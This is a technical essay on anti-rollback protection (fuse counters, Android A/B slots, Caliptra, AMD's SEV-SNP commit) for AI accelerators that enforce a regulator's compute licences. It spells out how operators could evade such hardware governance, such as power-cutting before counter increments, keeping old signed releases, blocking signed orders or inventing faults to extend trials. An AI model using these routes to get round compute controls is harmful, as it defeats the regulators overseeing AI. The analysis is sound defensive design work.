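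Nintendo raised the minimum version 21 times between the Switch's launch in March 2017 and the release of version 21.0.0 in November 2025, or about once every five months. At that pace, a counter with eight steps would last a little over three years. The HackerNoon version of the article gives a calculated capacity of 32 steps for the console. Switchbrew lists two fuse locations for this purpose, so the capacity may be larger.

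After an update, the console also checks that the fuses burned. An earlier revision, Switchbrew's *Fuses* (2018), describes how the console compares the fuse count with the new expected value at a later start-up and halts if they differ. An AI accelerator should do the same, since a fuse that silently failed to burn would leave the old release usable.

Microsoft began burning fuses to block downgrades on the Xbox 360 around 2007, according to the article on the Switch. After an update, owners of both consoles could no longer return to earlier system software, whether they wanted to run their own programs or disliked the new version. Replacing the fuses would mean physically altering the processor, which is too invasive and expensive to be practical, according to the HackerNoon version.

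Some Switch owners got around the fuses anyway. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the processor's permanent start-up code. Nintendo could not repair it remotely, and about 15 million consoles were already in use. Owners of those consoles can start their own software before the fuse check, so the burned fuses no longer matter. An AI chip's start-up code needs as much scrutiny as its fuses, because a similar flaw would let owners bypass every increase in the minimum version on chips already sold.

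### A power cut at the wrong moment

When a chip stores its minimum version in fuses, a power cut during an update causes no problem if the chip saves the new release before raising the minimum. For example, if the power fails between the two steps, the chip has a release with security version 3 and a minimum of 2, so the release passes the test *s* ≥ *m*.

Records that the chip itself writes are harder to protect. Suppose a governed chip keeps its usage meter in external flash and numbers each saved record with a counter in a security chip. The counter is at 7, and record 7 shows 18 hours of allowance left. The chip raises the counter to 8, but the power fails before it saves record 8. On restart, it finds a counter of 8 and a record numbered 7. It would find the same mismatch if the operator had restored an old copy of record 7 to regain the hours, so it cannot distinguish the two cases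 and locks itself out. Parno and colleagues point out that such a lockout is permanent, since the counter will always be ahead of any existing record.

Saving the record before raising the counter does not help if the two numbers must match exactly. A power cut between the two steps leaves the chip with record 8 and a counter of 7, and Hartono and colleagues' software refuses to start in that case too. The chip could accept a record one step ahead of the counter, but then the operator could cut the power just before each counter increase, keep both records, and restart from the one with more hours left. A signed policy file does not create this problem because only the regulator can produce one, so the chip can safely accept any policy file numbered at or above its counter.

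Parno and colleagues let the chip repeat a step that a crash interrupted. Protected memory holds a short fingerprint of all requests so far, and the host computer saves each request to disk before submitting it. After a crash, the host resubmits the saved request with the old record. The protected software checks the request against the fingerprint and accepts only the one that was in progress. The repeated step produces the same result, so an attacker gains nothing by causing a crash. *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) changes only one bit of permanent memory per step, the theoretical minimum. Storing those bits in fuses would still use the fuses up quickly.

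Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues (2017) object in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* that repeating a step works only for deterministic operations, which always give the same output for the same input. Marking a licence as used is deterministic, but a meter reading depends on how long the chip ran before the power failed, so the reading would have to come from trusted hardware and be treated as part of the request.

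Another approach is to raise the counter only once per start, as the PALÆMON service does in *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020). At start-up, the number in PALÆMON's database must equal the counter, and PALÆMON then raises the counter by one. It raises the number in the database only when it shuts down properly, so after a crash the two differ and that copy of the service can never restart.

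Gregor and colleagues accept this because they expect well-maintained machines with backup power and another copy of the service that can take over. Neither condition holds for an accelerator that has to recover by itself. PALÆMON also has a strict mode, in which an application that did not exit properly can restart only after a board of stakeholders approves.

Other designs keep the missing information elsewhere. In the design by Brandenburger and colleagues, each user of a service stores a small amount of data about its history, which lets users detect a server that has returned to an earlier state. They chose this partly because a hardware counter belongs to one machine and cannot move with the software. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) copies disk writes to other machines and restores lost data from them, which slowed most of the tests by no more than 19 percent.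 Both designs assume that the other parties are honest or that at least one copy survives. One operator may own every accelerator in a data centre and could roll them all back together, so the outside party would have to be the regulator.

Chu and colleagues also observe that a system which only detects old data turns a rollback attack into a denial of service. This is a serious weakness for a cloud customer attacked by the host. On a governed chip, a lockout is a reasonable response to an attack, because the operator who restores old data is the one who loses the use of the chip. However, a power failure can also lock out an honest operator.

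When the record and counter disagree, the simplest compromise is for the chip to assume only that its allowance has run out, set it to zero and request a new licence. Petrie's design has much the same effect, since a power cut wipes out the rest of the current licence but never permanently disables the chip. Shorter licences reduce the loss. If licences were capped at about eighteen and a half hours, a power cut would waste less than a day's allowance.

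If the chip instead saves its meter regularly and resumes after a crash, it has to save often. If it saved once an hour, an operator could cut the power after 59 minutes, restart, and repeat, doing nearly all the computing without it being metered. Saving every minute would remove the benefit of doing this if a restart takes several minutes, but it would wear out a TPM counter rated for 300,000 writes in about seven months. A replay-protected flash block could handle that rate for more than 8,000 years.

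### Counters in AI accelerators

A manufacturer can state that a chip has rollback protection without saying how many times the minimum version can be raised. If a chip has 30 spare bits, the low end of Petrie's guess, and each raise uses three fuses, the minimum can be raised ten times. On the H100 NVL, a separate security device provides rollback protection, so the minimum version may be stored outside the GPU's own silicon.

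Caliptra is the most detailed public design close to AI hardware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started the project to give data-centre chips a common security component. But CHIPS Alliance lets the company that builds the chip choose the number of component counters and the number of steps in each, and protection for individual components is optional. One accelerator containing Caliptra could therefore run out of steps years before another.

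A regulator that plans to rely on a particular accelerator should therefore ask its manufacturer how many steps each counter has, which pieces of firmware share a counter, and whether anything on a chip as sold can still switch off the check. It should also ask how many steps remain on used chips. In Caliptra, a new owner inherits the previous owner's minimum, so a second-hand accelerator may have few steps left.

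## Choosing when to make the minimum permanent

Until a chip's minimum rises, an honest operator can undo a faulty update, and an evader can keep using the old rules. The designer has to choose which event raises the minimum.

There are four main rules to choose from.

1. Raise on installation. The chip raises its minimum once it has checked the new release's signature, before the release has done any work.
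2. Raise after the first successful start. The chip runs the new release, tests whether it works, and then raises the minimum.
3. Raise after a trial period. The chip accepts both the old and new releases for a fixed time.
4. Raise by a separate command. Nothing happens until somebody orders the raise.

Release 3.0 from the first example, with its wrong key and its lower limit on licences, shows how they differ. In the table, "stuck" means the operator has to wait for a corrected release.

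| Rule | The release never starts | It starts but has the wrong key | The new limit halts honest jobs, and operators notice on day six | How long the old rules stay available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On installation | Stuck | Stuck | Stuck | Not at all |
| After the first successful start | Can go back | Depends on the test | Stuck | Until the test succeeds |
| After a 15-day trial | Can go back | Can go back | Can go back | 15 days |
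| By separate command | Can go back | Can go back | Can go back, if nobody has sent the command | Until the command takes effect |

The first-start rule protects the operator only from faults that its test of success detects. Release 3.0 starts normally and then finds no licence that matches its key. If the chip counts reaching the licence check as success, it raises the minimum and the operator cannot return to release 2.1. If the chip must first accept a genuine licence and finish a short calculation, the operator discovers the wrong key while release 2.1 still works. A start-up test would not catch the shorter allowance, though, because the chip does what the developers intended.

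An operator could make the test fail on purpose, for example by cutting the power before the chip records a success. This gains the operator no more than declining the update, so the regulator can treat a chip whose update keeps failing like one that never installed it.

### Two slots on an Android phone

Android phones use a version of the first-start rule. Most keep two copies of the system software in separate storage areas called slots. The phone runs from one slot while the updater writes the new version to the other. At the next restart the phone tries the new version, and if that fails it returns to the old slot.

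Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* documents the code that checks a phone's software at start-up and gives the rules for the minimum. Android calls the security version a *rollback index*. Separately signed parts of a release can have their own indexes. The phone stores a minimum for each index position and rejects a release if any of its indexes is below the matching minimum.

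In the project's example, slot A has the indexes 42 and 101, and slot B has 43 and 103. Suppose B holds the update.

| Stage | Stored minimums | Slot A (42, 101) | Slot B (43, 103) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B installed but not yet proven | 42, 101 | Starts | Starts |
| Phone gives up A | 43, 103 | Refused | Starts |

While both slots must stay usable, the stored minimums can be no higher than 42 and 101, the lower of the two slots' values at each position. Raising either minimum by one would make slot A unusable, because a release has to pass at every position.

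If a governed chip stores separate minimums for firmware and policy, setting each to the lower of the two slots' versions can make the chip accept a release that neither slot holds. For example, one slot might hold firmware 4 with policy 2, and the other firmware 3 with policy 3. To keep both slots usable, the chip has to set its minimums at firmware 3 and policy 2, so it will also accept firmware 3 with policy 2. That release combines the older firmware's flaws with the looser rules of policy 2. The designer can avoid this by changing only one of the two numbers at a time and finishing that increase before starting the next.

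The project gives two methods for deciding when to raise the stored minimums, depending on what the operating system allows. Android permits a return to the old version only when the new one turns out not to work. On such a system, the minimums should rise only from a slot that the phone has marked successful. The start-up code can do this by raising them when it starts a slot that already has the mark. The first start of a new version then leaves the minimums unchanged. After the system runs and marks its slot successful, the next restart raises them.

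Phones restart often enough for this method to work. A server full of AI accelerators may run for months between restarts, and its operator chooses when to restart it. A governed chip that used the same method would let the operator keep the old rules available by putting off a restart.

The other method suits systems that let users return to an earlier version at will. The start-up code sets each minimum to the largest value that still lets every usable slot start. With two slots, the minimum stays one release behind the newest. For example, if the slots hold security versions 1 and 2, the minimum is 1. When version 3 overwrites version 1, the minimum becomes 2. The phone has to verify all its usable slots at every start, which can slow it down. The project built this method into an experimental package that it later deprecated.

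A trailing minimum is convenient for an operator, who can always return to the previous version. It would be awkward for a regulator who tightens a rule, because the old rule would stay available on every chip until the next release, however long that took, even if the new rule was working well.

A device without a second slot has nothing to fall back on, and the project advises raising the minimums before starting the new version, which is close to the installation rule.

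Android's unlock feature should not carry over to governed chips at all. An owner can unlock the phone, which erases the user's data and resets every stored index to zero. While the phone is unlocked, it can start even if a version check fails. This makes sense on a phone because the check protects the owner, but on a governed chip it would let the operator remove the rules.

### A spare copy that the phone refuses

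Raising the minimum can disable the fallback slot, as Google found in August 2022 when it released Android 13 for the Pixel 6, 6 Pro and 6a. Google announced the release in *Android 13 Released* (2022), a series of posts to developers. Two days later, it added that the update raised the anti-rollback version of the *bootloader*, the program that starts the operating system, so owners could not reinstall Android 12. The next day, it warned that some phones could become unable to start.

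The problem arises in four steps.

1. The phone installs Android 13 in one slot and starts it successfully. The other slot still holds Android 12 with its older bootloader.
2. The phone now refuses the older bootloader, so the second slot is useless as a fallback.
3. The owner later writes a faulty build over the working copy of Android 13.
4. That build fails, the phone falls back to the other slot, and the old bootloader there fails the version check.

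Neither slot can start. The fix was to start Android 13 once and then manually load the full update package again, which wrote it to the second slot.

The people at risk were mostly enthusiasts and developers who install builds by hand. 9to5Google's *Google posts additional instructions for Pixel 6 owners that flashed Android 13* (2022) describes what each slot would hold after successive monthly updates. The August update put Android 13 in slot B and left Android 12 in slot A, and the September update would then overwrite slot A. For about a month, therefore, an owner who took the normal updates had a fallback copy that the phone would refuse to boot, which would matter only if the running copy failed during that time.

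Those people have to unlock the phone first, and even then they could not return to the ordinary Android 12 builds. Unlocking clears the indexes described above but evidently does not reset the bootloader's own version. Google reissued Android 12 with the updated bootloader for developers who needed the older system (Google, *Developer Support images for Pixel*).

Google has since raised the minimum version number on other models and repeated the warning. Google says the May 2025 update raised it on the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 families, and 9to5Google reported the same notice for the Pixel 10 models a year later. In *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices*, Google still tells owners to fill the second slot themselves.

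A maker of AI accelerators can avoid the problem by having the chip raise the minimum last. The chip installs the new release in the second slot without raising the minimum. Once that release has proved reliable, the chip copies it over the old release in the first slot, and only then raises the minimum. If the power fails between the last two steps, both slots hold a release that the chip accepts. If the chip raised the minimum before copying, it would reject the old release, and damage to its only copy of the new one would leave it with nothing to start.

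The copy protects against a damaged file or a failed later installation, but not against a fault in the release itself, since both slots now contain the same code. To handle such a fault, the manufacturer has to either wait before raising the minimum or repair the fault afterwards with a new release.

### Running version 10, minimum 7

A release can carry both its own version number and a separate minimum version that the chip will accept. Caliptra, an open security design for data-centre chips, works this way for some of its firmware. In CHIPS Alliance's example, a release has security version 10 but sets the minimum at 7. A chip running it can still return to versions 7, 8 and 9, but refuses version 6. When the manufacturer is satisfied with version 10, it can publish a release that sets the minimum at 10.

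The specification describes this as a way to roll out a release in stages. A manufacturer could publish version 10 with a minimum of 7, watch it for two weeks on chips in several data centres, and then replace it on the download site with an otherwise identical build that sets the minimum to 10. An operator who updates six months late would normally get the second build, and would have no trial period because other operators had already done the testing. But an evader could keep a copy of the first build, so the regulator would still need a way to check which minimum each chip has stored.

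In Caliptra, the request to raise the minimum is part of a signed release rather than a separate command, and the chip's permanent start-up code carries it out before any replaceable firmware runs. An attacker who takes control of the running firmware therefore cannot burn the fuses. Otherwise, the attacker could push every counter to its limit and make all existing releases permanently unusable on those chips.

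The start-up code also rejects a component list whose requested minimum is higher than the list's own security version. Without that check, a typo could produce a release that makes the chip reject that same release.

Caliptra does not keep the minimum version separate from the running version for all its firmware, although the specification's overview says the two are independent. The later rules differ for Caliptra's own core firmware and for the main manifest, a signed list of the firmware that the rest of the chip may load. The manifest's security version also applies to the firmware of the controller that manages start-up.

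| Firmware | What sets the new minimum |
|---|---|
| Caliptra's core firmware | The firmware's own security version |
| Main manifest and the controller's firmware | The manifest's own security version |
| List of component versions | A separate minimum in the list |
| Individual components, where the chip maker gives them counters | A separate minimum for each component |

The first two rows use the installation rule, under which the chip raises the minimum in its fuses during the same start-up in which it authenticates a new release. For example, when the chip authenticates core firmware with security version 10, it raises the minimum to 10 and can no longer run versions 7 to 9. If the new firmware has a fault that appears only once it runs, the chip can no longer return to the older version by the time the fault appears.

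A manufacturer building a governed chip on Caliptra would therefore have to choose carefully where to put the licence check. If the check is part of the controller's firmware, every increase in the security version takes effect at the first start, with no trial. If the check is a component with its own counter, the manufacturer can delay raising the minimum. But the main manifest also covers that component, so a release that increases the manifest's security version makes the chip reject the old manifest. To be able to return easily to the old release, the manufacturer has to increase the component's security version and leave the manifest's unchanged.

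For firmware that follows the installation rule, the manufacturer can control when the minimum becomes permanent only through the security version. It could publish a new licence check under the old security version, let operators try it, and then publish the same code under a higher one, though this requires a second release.

### Provisional firmware on AMD servers

AMD's server processors have a commit command. Their SEV-SNP feature, which protects a cloud customer's virtual machine from the company that runs the server, depends on firmware in a security processor inside the CPU. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) documents the interface to that firmware.

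Cloud companies want to update this firmware without shutting down their customers' virtual machines. The abstract of KVM Forum's *Supporting SEV firmware hotload in KVM* (2025), a talk for Linux virtualisation developers, includes the ability to roll an update back. Andersen (2026), in *[RFC v1 6/6] crypto/ccp*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel, shows how this would work on a running server. The server loads the new firmware provisionally, and the provider's software issues a command called SNP_COMMIT once the provider is satisfied with the result. A provider that wants to go back must not issue the command. The proposed code also blocks the update while virtual machines that use the older version of AMD's protection are running.

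Lendacky (2024), in the change that added the command to Linux, explains that nobody can replace committed firmware with an earlier version. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the command takes no input. It commits whatever firmware is currently installed, so it cannot raise the minimum past the running version.

The commit also updates the version in the processor's attestation reports to match the installed firmware. Customers use these reports to decide whether to trust a server with their data. Updating the version at the commit is sensible because the provider can still bring back the old firmware and its flaws until then. A report that gave only the new version before the commit would reassure customers too early.

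In AMD's design, the server's owner decides when to commit. This works because customers can refuse to send data to a server that reports an old version, so a provider that delays too long risks losing business. The owner of a governed chip has no such customers pressing for stricter rules, and an owner who wanted to evade the rules would never commit. A governed chip can use AMD's provisional stage, but someone other than its owner has to control how that stage ends.

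### Ending the trial when nobody acts

The designer also has to decide what happens when no instruction arrives. If the chip stays in its provisional state until it receives a signed order to raise the minimum, the operator can block the order, because the operator controls every connection to the chip.

A better default is for the chip to raise its minimum when the trial ends unless it has received a signed order to hold off. An operator who wants to keep the old version would want to deliver that order but cannot forge it. Honest operators with a faulty update want the same order, and they can load it by hand if their chips have no network connection, much as they would load licences in Petrie's design. The drawback is that a faulty release can become permanent if the regulator doesn't reply in time.

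The chip also needs to measure the length of the trial in a way its operator cannot interfere with. The operator can reset an ordinary clock on the circuit board, but cannot reverse the record the chip already keeps of Petrie's licences. A trial could therefore end after the chip has used two more of Petrie's sample licences, or about fifteen days of computing.

If the new release kept this count itself, an operator could stop it by returning to the old release and staying there. So the new release has to write its deadline to protected storage when it first starts, and the permanent start-up code has to enforce that deadline whichever version is running. A manufacturer cannot add this enforcement to chips it has already sold, because it cannot change their start-up code.

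The chip should limit the size of each raise, whatever triggers it, so that one badly numbered release cannot use up the whole range. Example code for small devices from Android Open Source Project (2017) raises a minimum only from a slot that the device has marked successful, and never by more than a billion at once. Android's indexes are 64-bit numbers, so a device could make more than 18 billion raises of that size. A fuse counter with eight steps needs a much tighter limit, perhaps one step per raise.

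Copying the Android code exactly could leave a chip that had missed several updates unable to install the current one, because the code refuses to start a release that asks for too large an increase in the minimum. It would be safer to run the release and raise the minimum one step at each start until it reaches the target.

### How long to wait

A simple formula weighs the loss from raising the minimum too early against the cost of raising it too late:

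C(T) = p·L·e^(−T/m) + a·T

*T* is the number of days between installing the update and raising the minimum, and *C(T)* is the expected cost of waiting that long. The other symbols are:

- *p*, the probability that the update has a fault serious enough to make operators want to go back;
- *L*, the extra loss if they discover the fault after the minimum has risen;
- *m*, the average number of days before a fault shows itself;
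- *a*, the cost of each day on which chips will still accept the old version.

The formula assumes that a fault that has not yet appeared has the same chance of appearing each day. The chance that it stays hidden for *T* days is then e^(−T/m). The first term is the chance of a hidden fault multiplied by the loss it would cause, and the second is the loss from leaving the old version available.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that *p* is 0.02, *L* is 1,000 units of money, *m* is 5 days and *a* is 0.2 units a day.

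| Days of waiting | Expected loss from a hidden fault | Cost of leaving the old version usable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 60 | Almost 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The best time to raise the minimum is when one more day of waiting would save as much as it costs. An extra day reduces the expected loss by (p·L/m)·e^(−T/m) and costs *a*. Setting the two equal gives

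T = m·ln(p·L/(a·m)).

Here *p·L* is 20 and *a·m* is 1, so *T* is 5 × ln 20, or about 15 days. The total cost is about 4, compared with 20 if the chip raises its minimum when it installs the update.

As a rough estimate from the same figures, the first-start rule alone reduces the cost from 20 to 10 if half of all serious faults show up in the start-up test. The best additional wait is then about eleven and a half days, which reduces the cost further to 3.3, so it is worth having both a good start-up test and a trial period.

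If *p·L* is no greater than *a·m*, the best wait is zero, which can happen with a security fix. The formula gives very different answers for releases C and D of the five-release example, which have different invented figures.

| Release | *p* | *L* | *m* | *a* | Best wait | Cost with that wait | Cost with no wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, closes a serious hole | 0.01 | 1,000 | 5 days | 5 | None | 10 | 10 |
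| D, tightens a limit and replaces the meter | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 days | 1 | 23 days | 33 | 100 |

A single trial period would not suit every update, so the manufacturer could specify the length of the trial in each signed release, up to a maximum set in the chip.

A manufacturer that can publish a corrected release quickly needs a shorter trial, because operators lose less when they are stuck on a faulty one. If *L* falls from 1,000 to 200 in the first illustration, the best wait drops to about 7 days and the cost to 2.4. Spending money on faster repair therefore also gives evaders less time.

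The cost is not very sensitive to a mistake in *m*, the hardest figure to estimate. Suppose the manufacturer waits 15 days because it expects faults to appear after 5 days on average, but the true average is 20. The cost is then about 12.4, compared with about 10.4 for the best possible wait of 32 days.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the daily cost *a* is constant, but it rises once the old version's flaw becomes public. Suppose somebody publishes instructions for forging licences under the old release on day 10 of the 15-day trial, and the daily cost jumps from 0.2 to 5. Waiting another day would then cost 5 and reduce the expected loss by only about 0.54, so the manufacturer should raise the minimum immediately, even though five days of the trial remain.

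A fixed trial period cannot respond to this. The chip would need to accept a signed order that ends the trial early, and an evader would try to stop the order from reaching the chip. The regulator could put the order inside the next licence, which the operator has to load to keep the chip working. Chips would go on accepting the old release until their current licence expired, so shorter licences would make the order take effect sooner.

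The harm from evasion may not be proportional to the length of the trial either, because training a large AI model takes a long, continuous stretch of computing. If a forbidden training run needs 20 days under the old rules, a 15-day trial may do the public very little harm and a 25-day trial a great deal. In that case the regulator should keep the trial shorter than the run it most wants to prevent, even if the formula recommends a longer one.

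Some faults appear only on certain dates. A meter that fails at the end of a quarter will work throughout a 15-day trial in the middle of one, so the trial won't reveal the fault. Testing can find such faults sooner, for example by running the release with its clock set forward. Faults that appear only on unusual jobs are harder to find, and a trial covers them only if the chips in it do varied work. A thousand accelerators running the same program may reveal little more than ten would.

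The formula also adds up harms that fall on different people. Operators bear most of the loss from a stuck chip, while the public bears the risk from evasion. An operator asked to propose a trial period would give little weight to *a*, and a regulator might give too little to *L*, yet both would get a sensible-looking number from the formula.

Operators who prefer the old rules also have a reason to invent faults, and if every complaint extended the trial, they could extend it indefinitely. The regulator should grant an extension only for a fault that the manufacturer can reproduce, so operators would have to report faults in enough detail for the manufacturer to repeat them. There is no history of policy updates on governed chips from which to estimate how often they go wrong, so the first few trials will have to rest on guesses about *p* and should probably be longer than later ones.

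## Undoing a faulty update

No trial period catches every fault, so a manufacturer needs a plan for a bad release already running on thousands of chips. It has to find the fault, check which chips have raised their minimum allowed version, and choose a fix that those chips will accept.

### Before choosing a cure

The manufacturer starts by reproducing the fault on one of its own chips, in the same kind of server and with the same settings as the operator who reported it. It needs to know whether the release is stricter or looser than intended, and whether the mistake is in the rules or in the code that enforces them. If the rules set a ceiling of eighteen hours instead of eighty, jobs halt too soon because of a mistake in the rules. A meter that counts every cycle twice also halts jobs too soon, but the mistake is in the code, and restoring the old ceiling would only hide it.

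On the same day, the manufacturer should stop distributing the release and ask operators who have not installed it to wait. If some chips are still in their trial period, it should also sign the order that delays raising the minimum version. This applies whether the release is too loose or too strict. An evader will keep running a loose release whether or not the minimum is raised, while an honest operator may want to return to the previous release. The exception is when the previous release has a hole that attackers already know how to use.

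The manufacturer then has to learn the stored minimum on each chip. Chips in the same data centre can differ because operators install updates at different times, and some will have downloaded the release without restarting. In CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra design, the running firmware checks a new release, but the permanent start-up code burns any fuses only during the reset that follows. An operator who hears of the fault before that reset should still be able to discard the release without losing anything.

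Attestation of the kind that Petrie proposes would give the manufacturer each chip's stored minimum, which the release number alone does not reveal.

### Four faults and their cures

| Fault | Minimum not yet raised | Minimum already raised |
|---|---|---|
| Rules too strict | Hold off the raise. Operators reinstall the previous release while the manufacturer prepares a corrected one. | Reissue the earlier rules with a security version the chip accepts. Operators wait for it. |
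| Rules too loose | Publish a corrected release with a higher security version, then raise the minimum past the faulty one. Honest operators can use the previous release meanwhile. | Make the same correction and raise. Honest operators have to run the loose release until the correction arrives. |
| Update path broken | Restart from the fallback slot and install a corrected release from there. | Load a corrected release through a recovery route in the permanent start-up code. Without such a route, replace the hardware. |
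| Chip does not start | The chip returns to the fallback slot by itself. | Load a corrected release through the recovery route. Without one, replace the hardware. |

Under strict anti-rollback rules, fixing a faulty release only works if a halted chip can still install an update. If release 3.0, which has the wrong key, checks for a licence before starting its updater, the chip cannot install the correction. The updater therefore has to work without a licence.

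An update that makes the rules too loose may go unnoticed for longer, because the operators who benefit will not complain. The regulator might hear about the fault from a security researcher or an inspector, or notice that some chips are doing far more work than their licences allow. By then the trial period will probably have ended.

A broken updater is even easier to miss. If the new release contains a damaged copy of the manufacturer's public key, its updater rejects every file, but the chip still computes normally. Nobody notices until the next release fails to install, perhaps three months later. The chip should therefore test its updater during the trial, for example by installing a signed package that changes nothing, and raise the minimum version only if the test succeeds.

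The recovery route must also enforce the minimum security version, or evaders would use it to load old releases. CHIPS Alliance assumes that an attacker may control the chip's storage, recovery interface or network boot server. Caliptra's start-up code checks the firmware's security version against the fuses however the firmware was loaded, so a recovery interface can restore a chip without letting its operator return to the old rules.

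### Reissuing the earlier rules

A *reissue* is a new release that contains earlier rules or code but has a security version the chip still accepts. CHIPS Alliance describes it as the way to recover from mistakenly raising the minimum security version. Google did something similar for Pixel developers when it republished Android 12 with the newer bootloader. The alternative is a one-off signed permission to run an old release, which the next section covers.

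The five-release example shows how a reissue works. Suppose the manufacturer assigned security version 3 to release D, which lowers the allowance, and version 4 to release E, which repairs D's meter. Every chip that installed E now has a minimum version of 4. The regulator then learns that the lower allowance halts legitimate jobs and agrees to restore the old one.

1. Take the earlier rule, and only the rule. Here it is a single value, the 10^15 cycles from release C.
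2. Put it into the newest code. The engineers start from release E, which has the repaired meter, and change that one value.
3. Choose a security version. The highest minimum on any chip is 4, so the new release, F, also gets 4, and it asks for no further raise.
4. Sign it, with the signatures of everyone whose approval the chip requires.
5. Test the signed file on chips with a minimum of 4, and on chips that skipped D and E and still have a minimum of 2. Release F should start, accept a genuine licence for 10^15 cycles, reject a forged one, and install a further update.
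6. Distribute it, beginning with the operators whose jobs have halted.

A manufacturer under pressure will be tempted to skip step 2 and sign release C again with the number 4. That would restore the old allowance within hours, but it would also restore everything else in C. If someone later finds a flaw in C's old meter, the chip's version check will treat the re-signed release the same as E, because both are numbered 4. Blocking it would then require raising the chip's minimum version number to 5, which would block E and F as well.

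The reissue would be useless to the chips that need it if its number were below 4. A number above 4 would work but have no benefit, because the only reason to number F higher than E is to be able to block E later. There is no need to block E, since an operator who goes back to it from F only gets stricter rules.

In Caliptra, a component's security version can appear both in the component's own file and in a signed list. The updater rejects the whole bundle if the two differ, so an engineer who changes only one of them produces a reissue that no chip will install. Caliptra's fuses also include a field for the main manifest's maximum security version, which a reissue can't exceed.

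### What a reissue costs

Delay is usually the biggest problem, and there is no record of how long a reissue would take on a governed chip. Phone makers averaged 99 days in Busch and colleagues' study, which is a discouraging comparison. A cloud company with idle accelerators would press its supplier much harder than a phone owner can, but the engineers would still have to build and test the release.

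The engineers can do much of that work in advance. While building release D, they can also build a twin with D's code and C's allowance, and test it on development chips that accept a test key. If D's allowance proves too low, the twin needs only a signature and a short final test. The manufacturer should leave it unsigned until then, because if a signed copy leaked, any operator could install it to get the old allowance, and D's minimum would not block it.

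Everyone who approved the faulty release has to approve the reissue, and someone has to reach them, perhaps on a weekend. Each reissue also gives operators another validly signed file with looser rules, which they can keep.

Loosening a rule uses no fuse steps, but tightening it again uses one. Suppose the regulator settles on a compromise of 4 × 10^14 cycles, or about three days. The release with this limit needs security version 5, because otherwise operators could return to F and its larger allowance. The regulator has then used two steps for one intended policy change, and a counter with eight steps has three left.

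A trial period can save one of those steps. If the manufacturer learns of the fault in D before any chip has raised its minimum to 3, it can cancel the raise, publish the reissue with version 2, and reuse 3 for its next attempt. Chips would still accept D, so this is safe only if D has no fault other than being too strict.

A reissue is itself an update, so it cannot help a chip that no longer takes updates. A chip without a network connection can still be given a reissue, but a chip with a broken updater cannot, unless it has a recovery route. There will also be no reissue if the manufacturer has closed, lost its signing key or stopped supporting the product. An operator in another country may also worry that a government will forbid the manufacturer to sign one. In each case, the chip keeps its strict rule for as long as it runs.

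### Separate numbers for rules and code

In the reissue above, the engineers had to take one value from release C and leave out the rest. If the rules are in their own file, as suggested earlier, the engineers can skip that step. The manufacturer publishes a new policy file with the old allowance and a current version number, without changing the firmware.

This makes the reissue safer, because it cannot bring back an old flaw in the code or accidentally drop a later fix. It is also faster, because the test has to cover only one changed value and only the people responsible for the policy have to sign.

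But separation also lets an operator combine files that the manufacturer never meant to go together. Suppose a chip has a firmware minimum of 4 and a policy minimum of 2. The operator installs the newest firmware, version 4, then loads policy version 2, which has a larger allowance than version 3. Both files have valid signatures and pass their version checks. To prevent this, someone must remember to raise the policy minimum separately.

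The newer code may also misread the older rules. Suppose the engineers change the meter to count in thousands of cycles, and an operator then loads a policy file written in single cycles. The chip reads a limit of 10^15 cycles as 10^15 thousand cycles, so an allowance of nearly eight days becomes one of about 21 years. An old file may also lack a limit that the regulator has since added. If the firmware treats a missing limit as no limit, the operator can escape the new rule by loading the old file, without changing any code.

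The firmware can prevent this by naming the oldest policy it will work with. Let *c* be the security version of the firmware and *p* that of the policy file, with stored minimums *m_c* and *m_p*. Let *q* be the lowest policy version that this firmware accepts, written inside the signed firmware. The chip runs the pair if both signatures are valid and

*c* ≥ *m_c*, *p* ≥ *m_p* and *p* ≥ *q*.

In the example, firmware 4 would have *q* = 3, so the chip would refuse policy 2 even though the policy fuses still allow it. An operator who wants policy 2 would have to return to older firmware with a lower *q*, which the firmware minimum of 4 prevents. The check uses no policy fuses, so the manufacturer can relax it in a later firmware release if *q* turns out to be too high. The chip would still accept a reissue of the old allowance because it is a new file with the number 3.

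Caliptra has several checks of this kind, although its version numbers all describe code. Its list of component versions begins with a format number, which the start-up code checks before using anything else in the list. The list also has its own security version and minimum. A governed chip's policy file could use the same layout, with a format number that changes whenever a field's meaning changes.

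If Caliptra's updater cannot read the security version inside a component, it logs a warning and skips the comparison with the list. It still compares the version given in the list with the fuses. This exception would be dangerous for policy files, so a chip that cannot read a policy file's version should refuse the file.

Caliptra's controller firmware shares its version number with the main manifest, so the version the chip reports is always the version it checked. A chip with separate version numbers for firmware and policy would have to include both numbers, and the minimum allowed for each, in its attestation for a regulator to tell which rules the operator could load.

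### OnePlus phones in January 2026

When OnePlus blocked downgrades on some of its phones in January 2026, it apparently had no reissue ready. Most of what is known about the mechanism comes from enthusiasts who reverse-engineered the software.

The first detailed account was DroidWin's *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!*, which credits a member of the XDA developers' forum. DroidWin reported that installing version 16.0.3.501 of ColorOS, the system on OnePlus phones in China, burned a fuse and raised the stored minimum from 0 to 1. According to Android Central's *OnePlus will brick your phone if you rollback*, the forum thread mentioned one OnePlus 13 owner who needed a new motherboard to use the phone again.

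DroidWin reported that OnePlus also removed its own downgrade packages for the OnePlus 12 and 13, which had let owners return to an earlier version of the system.

The company replied on 27 January in a statement to Android Authority. It confirmed only part of what the developers had claimed, and some details it gave did not match their account.

| Point | What developers and the press reported | What OnePlus confirmed |
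|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | Blocked | Blocked, as a temporary pause |
| Mechanism | A fuse that burns on installation | Nothing about fuses |
| Software versions | 16.0.3.500, .501 and .503 | "16.0.2.50x" |
| Phones outside China | Probably not affected yet | Affected |
| Reason | Unknown; one unproven theory concerned stolen phones | To "further strengthen device security" |
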